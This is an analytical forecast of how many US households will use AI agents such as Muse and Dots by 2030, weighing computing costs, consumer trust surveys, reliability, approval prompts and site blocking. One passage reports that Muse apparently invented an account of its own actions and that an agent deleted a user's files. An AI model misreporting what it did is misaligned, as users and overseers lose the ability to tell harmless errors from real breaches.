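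Most providers will probably combine these sources, as Meta plans to. A free version paid for by sellers and advertisers could reach most homes, while a minority pays for higher limits. The free version's reach should therefore determine the maximum share of homes that use an agent weekly. The 11 to 15 percent of homes that already pay for AI are a better starting point for estimating how many will use an agent heavily, at least until costs fall much further.

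### When computing limits adoption

A company can subsidise a free agent only as long as it can afford the loss, which is:

yearly loss = 12 × active users × (monthly computing cost per user − monthly revenue per user)

No provider has published its computing cost per active user, so the figures here are assumptions to show the method. Suppose an active user gives an agent 30 tasks a month and each costs the provider 20 cents. Computing then costs $6 per user each month. Suppose also that a quarter of users each make one $200 purchase a month through the agent and the provider takes 2 percent. Revenue then averages $1 per user, so the provider loses $5 per user each month.

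| Active users | Yearly loss |
|---|---|
| 13 million (one in each of a tenth of US homes) | $0.8 billion |
| 66 million (one in each of half of US homes) | $4 billion |
| 1 billion worldwide | $60 billion |

Meta took in $63.1 billion from advertising in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of about $250 billion a year. Covering the loss on half of American homes would take less than 2 percent of that revenue, but covering it for a billion users would take almost a quarter. Under these assumptions, computing costs would limit Muse's spread worldwide long before they limited it in the United States. Meta could also make up the loss by earning more from advertising. If its other apps earn $300 a year from an American user, a 20 percent increase would bring in the missing $5 a month.

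Meta's behaviour is roughly consistent with this. IT之家's *Meta CEO扎克伯格：长期烧钱的Muse和Reality Labs终于盈利在望* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg gave Muse's heavy use of computing as one reason for not launching it worldwide. But Meta opened Muse to users in Japan within days, so the limit must have been on the pace of expansion. The company says it is building enough computing capacity over the next few years to serve more than a billion people.

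OpenAI has less room to subsidise its agents. Forlini reports that OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year and is struggling to raise $20 billion from investors. If investors lost patience, OpenAI might have to keep Dots behind a subscription for longer, regardless of household demand.

Companies also can't always get computing quickly, even when they can pay for it. According to Forlini, Anthropic has signed purchase agreements worth $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, but warns investors that it may be unable to get enough. Opposition to data centers in many American communities could delay permits or stop some projects.

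A shortage of computing can flatten an adoption curve as though it had reached its ceiling, while people who want the product are still waiting for it. Waiting lists, tighter usage limits and postponed launches suggest a shortage, whereas heavy advertising and generous free trials suggest that the provider has spare capacity. The difference matters because a shortage can end in a day, as it did for Plus subscribers when OpenAI gave them Dots.

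### Cheaper tasks, but more of them

The cost of an active user is the cost per task multiplied by the number of tasks, and these two factors are likely to move in opposite directions. The next table continues the example with 13 million users and keeps revenue at $1 per user.

| Tasks per user each month | Cost per task | Monthly cost per user | Yearly result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 cents | $6.00 | $780 million loss |
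| 30 | 2 cents | $0.60 | $62 million profit |
| 90 | 2 cents | $1.80 | $125 million loss |
| 300 | 2 cents | $6.00 | $780 million loss |

If Meta achieves its tenfold improvement and people use Muse no more than before, the loss becomes a small profit. If they give it ten times as many tasks, the whole saving disappears. Revenue would probably rise too, but only from tasks that lead to a purchase.

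Use of agents seems to grow as they improve. According to TechSpot, Musk said SpaceX was seeing people use Grok Bot more each week as it became more useful. OpenAI is adding a background mode to make Dots constantly available, and an agent that works in the background can use computing power while its owner sleeps.

For example, a parent might ask an agent to watch for a cancellation in a swimming class that is full. Checking the booking page every ten minutes for 30 days takes 4,320 checks. If an AI model reads the page each time, at a tenth of a cent per check, the errand costs $4.32. Ordinary software could check the page for almost nothing and call the model only when something changes. Good engineering may therefore matter as much as cheaper models.

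In homes, the falling cost of computing will probably outweigh growth in use eventually. Unlike a programmer, who can always find more work for an agent, a family has a limited number of forms to fill in and groceries to order. Once an agent handles most of these tasks, further savings should reduce the cost per household, unless providers use the spare capacity for background work that nobody asked for. For software agents, computing costs therefore seem more likely to delay widespread use by a year or two than to lower its final level. Continued cuts to usage limits through 2027, despite cheaper models, would be evidence against that judgement.

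## Adjusting for trust, reliability and access to accounts

Even if an agent is free, people may not want it, it may fail too often, or banks, shops and websites may block it. Forecasters should treat these barriers separately because they change the adoption curve in different ways. Lack of interest lowers the maximum share of homes that adopt, since some never try an agent. Frequent failures lead people who have tried one to stop using it. Blocking limits what an agent can do, even for a family that wants and trusts it.

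### People who aren't interested

In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked the half of US adults who don't use chatbots to rate five possible reasons.

| Reason for not using chatbots | Major reason | Minor reason |
|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 60% | 23% |
| Concerned about use of personal information | 54% | 24% |
| Don't trust the information to be accurate | 45% | 30% |
| Don't know how to use them | 29% | 26% |
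| Think others will judge them | 3% | 11% |

About seven in ten non-users thought they were unlikely to use a chatbot in the next twelve months, and most of those said "not at all likely".

These answers imply a rough upper limit on chatbot use in the near future. If everyone who gave lack of interest as a major reason for not using chatbots stays away, at most 40 percent of non-users could start. Removing every worry about privacy and accuracy would then raise use from 49 percent of adults to no more than about 69 percent. Better security alone would persuade only some non-users.

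Lack of interest can fade, and Pew asked about chatbots. Someone who has nothing to ask a chatbot may still want an agent to fill out forms. But an agent needs more access to personal information than a chatbot does, so privacy could matter more for agents.

### What people say they would allow

The share of people who would let an agent spend their money depends heavily on how the survey question is worded. *Report claims most of us now trust a personal AI agent* (Hale, 2026) describes an Accenture survey in which one in ten consumers trusted agents to complete transactions without their approval, while 74 percent trusted a personal agent more than a best friend. These findings can both be true if most people would also want to approve purchases a best friend made for them.

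Visa surveyed 2,065 US consumers and found that 72 percent had used an AI assistant but only 23 percent trusted generative AI to handle payments, as Bacudo (2026) reports in *Visa survey finds trust gap in AI-powered payments*. When asked about Visa managing an agent's transactions, 61 percent said they would trust it. Visa has an interest in that result, but it is plausible because people already rely on card companies to refund fraudulent charges.

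People respond more negatively when surveys ask about their feelings. Deloitte found that 83 percent of respondents would feel anxious about an agent acting on their finances without their approval. Consumer Reports' *AI in Financial Services 2025 Report* (2026) covered five possible uses of agents and found that 56 to 74 percent of Americans were at least somewhat uncomfortable with each. People can be uncomfortable with a product and use it anyway, so these percentages are a poor estimate of how many will refuse.

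### Why distrust and use can coexist

Muse users connected accounts and bought things within weeks of the launch, despite the low trust reported in surveys. This is possible partly because Muse has reached few people. If 23 percent of the roughly 270 million US adults trust AI with payments, that is about 62 million people. Muse had about 10 million users set up in October, so it could grow sixfold without persuading anyone who distrusts AI with payments.

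Early users also differ from other people in how much they trust AI. In Cloaked's *How Americans Feel About Sharing Their Data With AI*, 36 percent of people who use the Meta AI chatbot trusted AI to keep their personal data secure, more than the users of any other AI tool. Among all Americans the share was 18 percent, according to PPC Land. Cloaked sells privacy software, which may have influenced its choice of questions, but that would not explain the gap. People who trust AI may be quicker to sign up, or they may come to trust it after using it without trouble. Webster (2026), in *Who Really Wants an AI Personal Assistant?*, reports that experience with AI is one predictor of who will hand over control first, and that people do so one step at a time.

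The surveys also ask about something slightly different from what Muse does. *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (Sataua, 2026) cites a Vogue Business survey in which 72 percent of respondents would not share card details with AI, and 31 percent would outsource shopping to an agent even if it understood their taste. Muse pays through Stripe's Link service after the user approves the total. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) states that the agent never sees the real credentials. Someone who would refuse to give an AI their card number could therefore still be willing to buy through Muse.

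People often use products they distrust. In Pew's survey, adults under 30 were the age group most likely to expect AI to have a negative effect on society (48 percent), but 66 percent of them used chatbots. Among people aged 65 and over, 35 percent expected a negative effect and 23 percent used chatbots. A good reputation doesn't guarantee use either. Morning Consult's *Why Consumer AI’s Adoption Story Has Outrun Its Reputation* reports that active use of Apple Intelligence declined over four months despite its strong reputation. It describes Meta AI as having wide reach but little permission from its users.

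Muse's early sales are therefore evidence about a willing minority, and surveys are better evidence about everyone else. It seems reasonable to estimate that 10 to 30 percent of adults would let an agent make payments in the next year or two. The lower end matches Accenture's result for purchases made without the user's approval, and the upper end is close to the shares in the Visa and Vogue Business surveys. The range does not apply to weekly use, which requires much less trust.

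Even surveys of past behaviour, rather than intentions, may be unreliable because people may not know what counts as an agent. EY (2026) found that 10 percent of people worldwide said they had used AI agents to buy products, while 11 percent said they let AI refill shopping carts and make purchases automatically. The second group should be no larger than the first. Some respondents may have been thinking of an ordinary repeat order for coffee or nappies.

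Trust could also fall as companies start earning money from agents. In a Quad/Harris Poll survey of 2,180 Americans, described in WrittenlyHub's *77% Users Use AI To Shop But Won't Let It Spend*, 75 percent said they would trust shopping agents less if paid advertising influenced the recommendations. Many shoppers may see little difference between paid advertising and the fees Meta plans to charge sellers, though the fees are not quite advertising.

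Trust also varies with income. In Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026), net trust in AI companies to use AI responsibly (the share who trust them minus the share who distrust them) is +11 points among people earning $100,000 or more and −22 among those earning under $50,000. Lower-income households were late to get smartphones, and a free AI agent may not reach them much sooner if they distrust the company that offers it.

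### How small errors add up

A person who trusts an agent will still stop using it if it keeps failing. If an errand has *n* steps and the agent gets each one right with probability *s*, independently of the others, the whole errand succeeds with probability *s*ⁿ.

| Success per step | 3 steps | 10 steps | 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 35% | 4% |
| 95% | 86% | 60% | 21% |
| 99% | 97% | 90% | 74% |
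| 99.9% | 99.7% | 99% | 97% |

Booking the swimming class takes about ten steps, counting the guide, the calendar, the login, the form and the payment. An agent that gets 95 percent of steps right would book the class only 60 percent of the time. To book it 95 percent of the time, the agent would have to get about 99.5 percent of steps right.

The formula underestimates success when an agent can notice and fix its own mistakes. If it fixed half of them, a 95 percent success rate per step would effectively become 97.5 percent, and the ten-step errand would succeed 78 percent of the time. However, failures tend to cluster. An agent that can't log in to one school's website will fail there every time, so a family at that school may have a success rate of zero on school forms even if the average across all families is high.

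Whether a given success rate is good enough depends on the errand. Suppose a successful errand saves a parent *a* minutes, a failed one costs *c* minutes to put right, and checking the result takes *k* minutes each time. Delegating saves time on average if the probability of success is above:

(c + k) / (a + c)

If an agent saves 15 minutes when it succeeds and wastes 45 when it fails, and checking its work takes 5, it has to succeed more than 83 percent of the time to save time overall. For reordering cat food, a success might save 5 minutes, a failure might waste 5, and checking might take almost no time, so any success rate above 50 percent would do. An agent that improves from 50 to 75 percent is still not worth using for the first errand, but a further rise to 85 percent makes it worthwhile. Use can therefore jump after a small improvement, and agents will become worth using for different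 chores in different years.

### Results on everyday tasks

OpenAI's LifeVal benchmark is the closest available measure of reliability at household errands. DoNews reports that OpenAI drew on surveys of how people spend their time, then asked 3,995 people what they most wanted a personal AI assistant to help with.

GPT-6 Astra's score of 80.6 percent is an average reward, not the share of errands it finished. *OpenAI, 사람의 일상 과제를 대신 처리하는 능력을 재기 위한 LifeVal 벤치마크* explains that each task's score is the average reward over several attempts, and that the overall score is the average across tasks. A model could therefore score 80 percent by completing four-fifths of the tasks perfectly, or by doing four-fifths of every task. A household could still use a meal plan that is four-fifths right, but not a school form with a fifth of the boxes empty.

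OpenAI's published examples also scored above the overall average of about 80 percent. Finding a kindergarten scored 93.1 percent, planning meals for a parent with diabetes 90.4 percent and organising flood volunteers 98.0 percent, so other tasks must have scored considerably lower.

OSWorld 2.0, another test, measures how well models operate a computer. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent and took about 40 minutes per task in a simulation of the delays, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 percent and took about 75 minutes. Speed matters a great deal when a class fills up within ten minutes of registration opening, but hardly at all for an errand that runs overnight.

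Models are clearly becoming more reliable, but a benchmark score is still a poor substitute for a family's own experience. Even if an agent completed 95 percent of errands, a household that gave it 30 a month would see at least one failure in about four months out of five. How many people stop using the agent will depend on how annoying or expensive those failures are.

### Failures in use

Some known failures did more than waste time. Summer Yue lost files after giving an OpenClaw agent access to her email. Wilkins (2026) reported on October 20, in *Meta's Muse AI Agent Caught Leaking Users' Intimate Personal Information*, that Muse was exposing sensitive chat logs that anyone could see without hacking skills.

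Another case shows how hard it can be to establish what went wrong. Jason Aten, a columnist for Inc., wrote that Muse had read his private messages without permission, which Meta denied. In *Muse privacy and trust*, Reece (2026) tested the claim by adding code to his own Mac app. The operating system blocked the app from reading the message database unless the user had granted full disk access. Trying to reach the database through another program triggered a warning that Aten would have noticed. Reece concluded that Muse probably hadn't read the messages without permission, but that it had made up its explanation of what it did.

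If an agent gives a false account of its actions, its user can't tell a harmless mix-up from a real breach. Reece expects technical evidence to do little to reassure people in any case, because many distrust Meta for older reasons. In 2019, for example, the US Federal Trade Commission fined the company a record $5 billion over privacy.

There is no public count of such failures per thousand users or errands, so a forecaster can't calculate a failure rate from news reports. More reports may just mean more users. Retention is a better sign of how users are reacting, though it doesn't show whether people quit because they lost files or because they were no longer interested.

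### Approval prompts

In Muse, a separate system called Sentinel decides whether to allow an action, block it or ask the user to approve it. Axios reports that Meta's executives were wary of having Sentinel ask too often, because people who have to approve every small action start to do so reflexively.

An agent's purchase requests are easy to approve by reflex because nearly all of them are harmless. They also arrive while the person is doing something else, and checking one properly means looking at the product, the address and the price, which is much of the work the person wanted to avoid. Many people accept cookie notices on websites in the same way.

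Asking for approval less often helps only if the system is good at choosing which actions to ask about. Suppose an agent asks for approval 100 times a month and one of those requests is harmful. Reading each request for ten seconds would take about 17 minutes. If the user reads only one in five and approves the rest, they have a 20 percent chance of catching the harmful one. If the system instead asks only about the ten actions it rates riskiest, and the user reads four in five of those, the chance rises to 80 percent when the harmful action is always among the ten, but only to 40 percent when it is among them half the time.

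Even a careful reader can miss a problem that the prompt leaves out. A checkout total would show that a car seat costs too much, but not that it is the wrong size for the child.

Narrow permissions avoid some of these prompts. Muse users can limit a permission to one service, one transaction or a set period, according to Axios. A parent could allow only payments to the swimming pool until the end of the month.

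Approval prompts also make adoption harder to measure. A household that approves everything without reading it is in practice letting its agent act unattended, but a company's records would show a user who confirms every purchase. Counting only households that have switched the prompts off would understate how many have no effective human check.

### Getting in

Many errands depend on organisations that never agreed to deal with an agent. Amazon, which has its own shopping assistant, has blocked Muse, and United Airlines and Resy also forbid automated agents. Shops have commercial reasons to keep agents out, since an agent skips advertisements and may take over the relationship with the customer. Restaurants and ticket sellers also face the risk that software will take every good table or seat.

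Even a few sites that block agents can have a large effect, because a few large shops account for much of what families buy online and each family has only one school portal. The effect is largest for errands that involve several sites. If an agent can use 80 percent of airline, hotel and restaurant sites, it can book all three parts of a trip only about half the time (0.8³ is 0.51).

Courts have only begun to decide whether customers may send an agent to a site whose owner objects. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 to stop its Comet browser from shopping in customers' Amazon accounts. In March 2026 a federal judge in California granted a preliminary injunction, reasoning that a customer's permission did not amount to Amazon's. An appeals court then put the order on hold. If the judge's reasoning prevails, large sites could shut out any agent they have not approved, even if their customers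 want to use it.

Several groups are working on ways to give agents access. Meta is developing a standard with Shopify and Walmart, which Osmonbekov reports is called the Personal Agent Protocol. *Meta’s Muse Launches as the Biggest Cross-App AI Agent Yet* (Cohen, 2026) lists three more standards from payment companies: Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, Mastercard's Verifiable Intent and American Express's ACE. In April the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets sign-in standards, started a working group on agents. Broadly, a shop needs to know which customer an agent represents and whether that customer authorised the purchase. A shared standard could provide this information without the agent having to pose as a human user.

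Competing standards may slow adoption, because a small shop has little reason to support one until it knows which will last. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, expects more businesses to join once agents have shown that they can operate safely, so better reliability could also improve access.

Forrester's *Consumers Aren’t Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents* cites the slow spread of Apple Pay in the United States despite its security, speed and convenience. Retailers as well as consumers slowed its adoption. The pharmacy chain CVS switched off Apple Pay in its shops within days of the launch in October 2014, and did not accept it until October 2018. Agents could face similar delays at individual retailers even if most customers are ready to use them.

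Consumer surveys can't measure how often sites refuse AI agents. A better measure would be the share of attempted errands that end because a site refuses the agent, broken down by type of errand. If that share stays high while the models improve, a forecaster should lower the estimate for unattended use more than the one for weekly use, since people can still ask a blocked agent to compare prices and then buy the product themselves.

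### Whether incidents slow adoption

A widely reported failure could in principle stop adoption. One test case is ChatGPT, which OpenAI took offline on March 20, 2023, because a bug had let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. The company later said that the bug might also have exposed payment details of 1.2 percent of the subscribers active during a nine-hour period.

Pew finished a survey the day before the incident and found that 14 percent of US adults had used ChatGPT. The share rose to 18 percent that July and 23 percent the following February. There is no sign that the incident stopped people from trying the product, although growth might have been faster without it. The measure also can't fall, because someone who quit over the incident would still have used ChatGPT.

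Facebook's daily user count did not fall after its largest privacy scandal. In March 2018 the public learned that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of users. Daily users in the US and Canada still rose from 184 million at the end of 2017 to 186 million a year later. But most of these users had friends and years of photographs on the site, and someone who has used Muse for six weeks has much less to lose by leaving.

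Physical harm may have larger effects, mainly through regulators. In October 2023 a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's permits that month, and General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024. Cruise's rival Waymo kept growing, from about 100,000 paid rides a week in August 2024 to 250,000 in April 2025. A forecast based only on Cruise would have missed this growth.

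Muse's own record is still too short to show whether Wilkins's report about exposed chat logs affected adoption, because Zuckerberg announced the figure of 10 million users only one day later. The earlier cases suggest that a leak at one company would do little to lower the ceiling on adoption of all agents. A failure serious enough for banks or regulators to cut off access is a bigger danger, because it would also stop families who still want an agent.

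## Putting the forecast together

This worked example forecasts the share of US households in which someone, in a given week, uses an AI agent that can act on an account or payment method, for the end of 2027, 2028 and 2030. A household counts if a parent's agent can log in to the swimming pool's website, even if it asks before paying, but not if the parent only asks the agent questions. The weights, adjustments and results are an original calculation, not a published forecast.

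### The starting point

Nobody has published this share, so the starting figure is an estimate. It relies mostly on Muse, which had 10.2 million US downloads by about October 20. Muse's worldwide downloads averaged about 510,000 a day in the thirty days to early December, roughly twice the rate of the first month, according to 金融界's *机构：过去30天Muse全球日均下载量接近翻倍，全球覆盖超7亿用户* (2026). But about 70 percent came from outside the US, leaving about 150,000 a day in the US. In mid-October Muse was gaining nearly twice that many US downloads a day, so its US growth slowed while its worldwide growth sped up.

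At these rates, Muse had probably reached 17 to 20 million US downloads by early December. 金融界 reports that 14-day retention rose from 23 percent in September to 37 percent on December 4, close to Facebook's 38 percent, though the newer figure may include many users outside the US. If a third of the Americans who downloaded Muse use it every week, it has about 6 million weekly US users. If half of those users have connected an account or a payment method, and few of them live together, about 2 percent of US households include such a user.

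Other agents add an unknown amount to this. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that Dots can now sign in to websites through a password manager, and that US subscribers to ChatGPT Plus are getting Wallet, a feature for purchases they approve. Many Dots users could therefore meet the definition within minutes of starting. OpenAI has more than 100 million paying subscribers, according to *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026), but that total covers every country and includes business plans.

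Two other figures bracket the estimate. The lower is AI's share of Black Friday payments, which 송 (2026) puts at less than 1 percent in *챗GPT 유료 구독자 1억 명 넘었지만…Dots 문자 대화는 프로 요금제 전용*. The share of homes with a connected agent could easily be higher, because people in those homes still buy most things themselves. The higher figure is the 8 percent of US adults who use agentic AI, according to a survey of 7,675 people described by Rijo (2026) in *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them*. Some of those adults may use it only at work, or may have meant a chatbot.

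A reasonable 80 percent range for the starting point is 1 to 4 percent. The calculation gives half the weight to 2 percent and a quarter each to 1 and 4 percent.

### How much the growth rate matters

If adoption can eventually reach 100 percent of households, the log-odds start at ln(0.02/0.98), or −3.89. Four years of growth at 0.45 a year add 1.8, which brings them to −2.09, or 11 percent of households.

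| Log-odds growth rate | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 a year | 3% | 4% | 6% |
| 0.45 a year | 3% | 5% | 11% |
| 1.0 a year | 5% | 13% | 53% |

The three forecasts for 2027 are within about three points of each other, but by 2030 the highest is more than eight times the lowest. An error in the starting point matters less but is still serious. At a growth rate of 0.45 a year, starting at 1 percent of homes leads to 6 percent in 2030, while starting at 4 percent leads to 20 percent.

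Growth rates from earlier products are better than three round numbers. The next table lists these rates, calculated from the survey and sales records using an adoption ceiling for each product. The ceilings for chatbots and robot vacuums are guesses, because adoption of neither product has clearly levelled off.

| Product | Part of the record | Ceiling | Log-odds growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots, matched by share | 2% at the end of 2022 (assumed) to 49% in February 2026 | 80% | 1.30 |
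| Smart speakers | 7% in 2017 to 33% in 2021 | 40% | 0.78 |
| Smartphones | 10% in 2009 to 53% in 2013 | 91% | 0.61 |
| Chatbots, matched by age | ChatGPT, 14% in March 2023 to 44% in February 2026 | 80% | 0.60 |
| Home internet | 20% in its second year to 60% in its seventh | 90% | 0.39 |
| Microwave ovens | 8% in 1978 to 79% in 1990 | 95% | 0.33 |
| Robot vacuums | At most 1% in 2004 to 13% in 2026 | 30% | 0.14 |

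Chatbots appear twice because "the same early stage" can mean the same age or the same share of users. Muse is three months old, and ChatGPT was nearly four months old when Pew found that 14 percent of adults had used it. Growth from there was moderate. Matching by share gives a faster forecast, because connected agents are in only about 2 percent of homes, and chatbots went from 2 percent to nearly half of adults in a little over three years. Matching by age seems better, since early ChatGPT use was largely people asking one question out of curiosity. But matching by share can't be dismissed, because OpenAI could give agents to hundreds of millions of ChatGPT users in a day.

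Most of the other records begin when 7 percent or more of people already had the product. They can't show how fast adoption grew from 2 percent, so applying their rates to agents assumes that the log-odds of adoption grew steadily from the start.

### Weights and adjustments

The weight on each curve is a judgement of how likely agents are to follow it. The two versions of the chatbot curve get 45 percent between them, because chatbots match software agents on price, equipment and users. Smartphones and smart speakers get 15 percent each, and home internet, microwaves and robot vacuums get 5 percent each. The remaining 10 percent goes to a failure like WebTV's, in which the share of homes with agents halves by the end of 2027 and stays there. That 10 percent is a guess, and it would be higher if only one company were selling agents.

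The price adjustment divides the rate of every product that people had to pay for by 1.15, the earlier estimate of how much falling prices sped up adoption. The chatbot rates stay as they are.

The trust adjustment lowers the ceiling to 50 percent of homes, except for the two products whose own ceilings are already lower. Rijo's headline figure, from the public relations firm Channel V Media, is that 40 percent of Americans would let AI agents act for them. By the earlier formula for two-adult homes, 40 to 64 percent of homes probably include at least one such person. People are more negative when asked about the next month. A Bank of America survey covered in *Tech companies want AI to shop for you* (Sataua, 2026) found that 72 percent of Americans did not plan to use AI for their holiday shopping. Many of them could change their minds by 2030, and a home can also adopt an agent for other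 tasks, such as handling school email.

| Curve | Weight | Adjusted rate | Adjusted ceiling | Share of homes in 2030, from 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots, matched by age | 25% | 0.60 | 50% | 16% |
| Chatbots, matched by share | 20% | 1.30 | 50% | 44% |
| Smartphones | 15% | 0.53 | 50% | 13% |
| Smart speakers | 15% | 0.67 | 40% | 17% |
| Home internet | 5% | 0.34 | 50% | 7% |
| Microwave ovens | 5% | 0.29 | 50% | 6% |
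| Robot vacuums | 5% | 0.12 | 30% | 3% |
| Failed products | 10% | – | – | 1% |

Each of the eight curves can begin from any of the three starting points, which gives 24 possible outcomes for each date. The weight of an outcome is the weight of its curve multiplied by the weight of its starting point. When the outcomes are sorted from lowest to highest, the median is the outcome at which the running total of weights passes 50 percent. The 80 percent range runs from the outcome at which the total passes 10 percent to the one at which it passes 90 percent.

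| Date | Median | 80% range | Households at the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 3.5% | 1% to 8% | 5 million |
| End of 2028 | 6% | 2% to 20% | 8 million |
| End of 2030 | 16% | 2% to 50% | 21 million |

The calculated upper ends were 7, 18 and 44 percent. The table shows slightly higher figures because the 50 percent ceiling may be too low. With a ceiling of 75 percent, the median for 2030 would rise by only one point, but the upper end would reach 62 percent. With a ceiling of 30 percent, the median would be 13 percent and the upper end 28.

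Without the adjustments for price and trust, the median for 2030 would be 18 percent and the upper end 66 percent. The adjustments therefore hardly change the central forecast, but the one for trust strongly affects the chance that agents reach most homes this decade. The weights are more open to dispute. Someone who thinks the fastest chatbot curve is irrelevant to agents can set its weight to zero, which lowers the median to 13 percent.

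The range is wide and awkward to use, but it reflects the uncertainty in the forecast. It includes both a product that stays as rare as it is now and one that half of homes use. None of the 24 outcomes for 2030 falls between 25 and 39 percent, but only because the calculation uses so few curves, so a result of 30 percent would not be surprising.

### Unattended use

Fewer homes will let an agent buy things or send messages without approval. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes an agent that detects a drop in a television's price and starts a refund request, but only "once you approve". A household that uses Dots this way counts toward the main forecast, not this one.

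Two figures give a rough idea of what share of connected households might stop requiring approval. About one in thirteen smart speaker owners regularly shopped by voice in 2020. The consulting firm Gartner classes 13 percent of the US population as "agentic adopters", people open to letting AI agents act for them. In Gartner's *Marketing Predictions for 2026*, 54 percent of this group said they would let AI complete a purchase automatically when it recognised something they seemed to want. The voice shopping figure is probably too low for a capable agent, and the 54 percent figure reflects what people say they would do with a hypothetical product. The geometric mean of these two figures is about 20 percent.

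Taking 20 percent of the main forecast gives 0.7 percent of households at the end of 2027, 1.2 percent in 2028 and 3 percent in 2030. The 80 percent range for 2030 is about 0.3 to 15 percent, which allows for errors in both the main forecast and the 20 percent. As a check, 7 percent of the population (54 percent of 13 percent) say they would allow this, and the comparable figure in the Accenture survey described by Hale was 10 percent. The median forecast therefore implies that fewer than half of these people will be doing it every week by 2030.

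### Humanoid robots

For humanoids, the limit is how many robots companies can make and sell to homes. Bank of America expects worldwide shipments to grow from 90,000 in 2026 to 1.2 million in 2030, according to Fortune (2026). At a constant growth rate, manufacturers would ship about 2.4 million over those five years. The 2026 forecast already looks high, since they shipped about 38,000 in the first nine months and would need to ship another 52,000 by the end of December.

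Most of these robots will go to workplaces. Morgan Stanley's *Humanoids* (2025) forecasts that about 90 percent of humanoids in 2050 will do industrial and commercial work. If a tenth of the 2.4 million go to homes and half of those homes are American, about 120,000 US households, or 0.1 percent, will have one at the end of 2030. The same method gives 0.02 percent for 2028 and 0.01 percent for 2027. The 80 percent range for 2030 is 0.01 to 0.5 percent. The upper end is close to what 1X alone could supply if it made 100,000 robots in 2028, doubled production in each of the next two years and sold them all to American homes.

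Morgan Stanley forecasts that about 10 percent of US households will have a humanoid by 2050, with slow growth until the mid-2030s. Its price estimate of about $150,000 in 2028 now looks too high, because 1X began taking orders for NEO at $20,000 five months after the forecast was published. The bank has also repeatedly raised its forecasts of humanoid shipments, according to a Chinese researcher quoted in Global Times (2026). NEO's lower price is a reason to expect adoption somewhat earlier than the bank did.

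### Published forecasts

Few published forecasts cover weekly use by households. Most cover spending, chatbot users or work, so they need some conversion before they can be compared with the 16 percent median.

The most careful forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute, whose panel of 339 AI experts makes regular forecasts alongside "superforecasters", people with an unusually accurate record. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18 percent of US work hours by 2030, up from 4.1 percent in late 2024. That is a log-odds growth rate of about 0.27 a year, or 0.39 if measured from the older baseline estimate of 2 percent that the experts had seen. The median expert also expected 15 percent of adults to use AI for companionship every day by 2030, up from 6 percent, which is a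 rate of about 0.2 a year. At rates of 0.2 to 0.39, connected agents would be in 4 to 9 percent of homes in 2030.

These experts may have been too cautious. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) shows that most of the panel's forecasts about AI capabilities had proved too slow by October 2026. The median forecast for the FrontierMath benchmark, for example, was 75 percent by 2030, but AI had reached 94 percent by September. The error on adoption was much smaller. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, and Todd gives the actual figure as 5.7 percent. Faster-than-expected progress in models therefore justifies only a modest increase in a household forecast.

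*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that both groups on the panel have since raised their expectations of AI's overall impact by 2040, superforecasters by about twice as much as experts. The panel's forecasters don't sell agents, though some work at AI companies. Murphy and colleagues also found that disagreement between experts accounted for 51 percent of the total variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty made up the rest. The range given here comes from one person's weights, so it is probably too narrow.

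Prediction platforms add little yet. Manifold's play-money market *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?* covers the panel's question about work. Its median is between 20 and 25 percent, slightly above the experts' figure, but so few people have traded in it that one person could shift the price. Metaculus gives a 74 percent chance on a question about a general-purpose robot costing about $20,000 by 2030. That question covers only the robot's abilities and price, so it could resolve "yes" even if almost no homes had one.

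Industry forecasts mostly cover shopping and vary widely. Morgan Stanley's *Here Come the Shopping Bots* (2025) forecasts that shopping agents will handle 10 percent of US online spending by 2030, or 20 percent in an optimistic case. Bain expects 15 to 25 percent, but its figure includes purchases that an agent only influenced. Gartner expects less than 10 percent of online revenue to come from generative AI shopping tools.

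Morgan Stanley's 10 percent is a share of online spending, not of homes. If 16 percent of households had a connected agent and spent as much online as everyone else, they would have to put 63 percent of their online spending through it to reach that figure. That seems too much for families who also shop in the usual way, so the bank's forecast implies wider adoption than the median here. Briefly's *Morgan Stanley* also reports the bank's estimate that nearly half of US online shoppers will use agents by 2030. This estimate is at the top of the 80 percent range, or above the comparable figure if it includes people who use an agent only once a month.

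Much of the optimism comes from loose definitions. Morgan Stanley estimated in late 2025 that 23 percent of Americans had bought something via AI in the past month, but AI's share of Black Friday payments a year later was below 1 percent. The survey presumably includes people who asked a chatbot for advice and then paid in an ordinary online shop. The research firm IDC uses an even looser measure. Its *AI gets personal* (2025) projects nearly 4 billion consumer users of generative AI worldwide in 2028, a figure that includes every kind of chatbot use.

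All these firms earn money from clients who want to know what to do about AI. Morgan Stanley serves investors and the companies they invest in, Bain sells strategy advice, and IDC and Gartner sell research to businesses. A large forecast makes their advice seem more urgent. But Gartner has the same incentive and tells its clients that consumers are not ready, so the incentive alone can't explain why their forecasts differ.

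### What should change the forecast

New evidence can change the starting point, the rate or the ceiling. For example, the curve for chatbots matched by age, which coincides with the median, gives a 2030 figure of 16 percent of homes. Adding 0.1 to its yearly rate raises that figure to 20 percent, and subtracting 0.1 lowers it to 12 percent.

| Observation | Change to the calculation | New median for 2030 |
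|---|---|---|
| A reliable count shows that 4% of homes had a connected agent at the end of 2026 | Start from 4% | 24% |
| The share reaches 5% by the end of 2027 | Start from 5% in 2027, with a rate of 0.8 | 28% |
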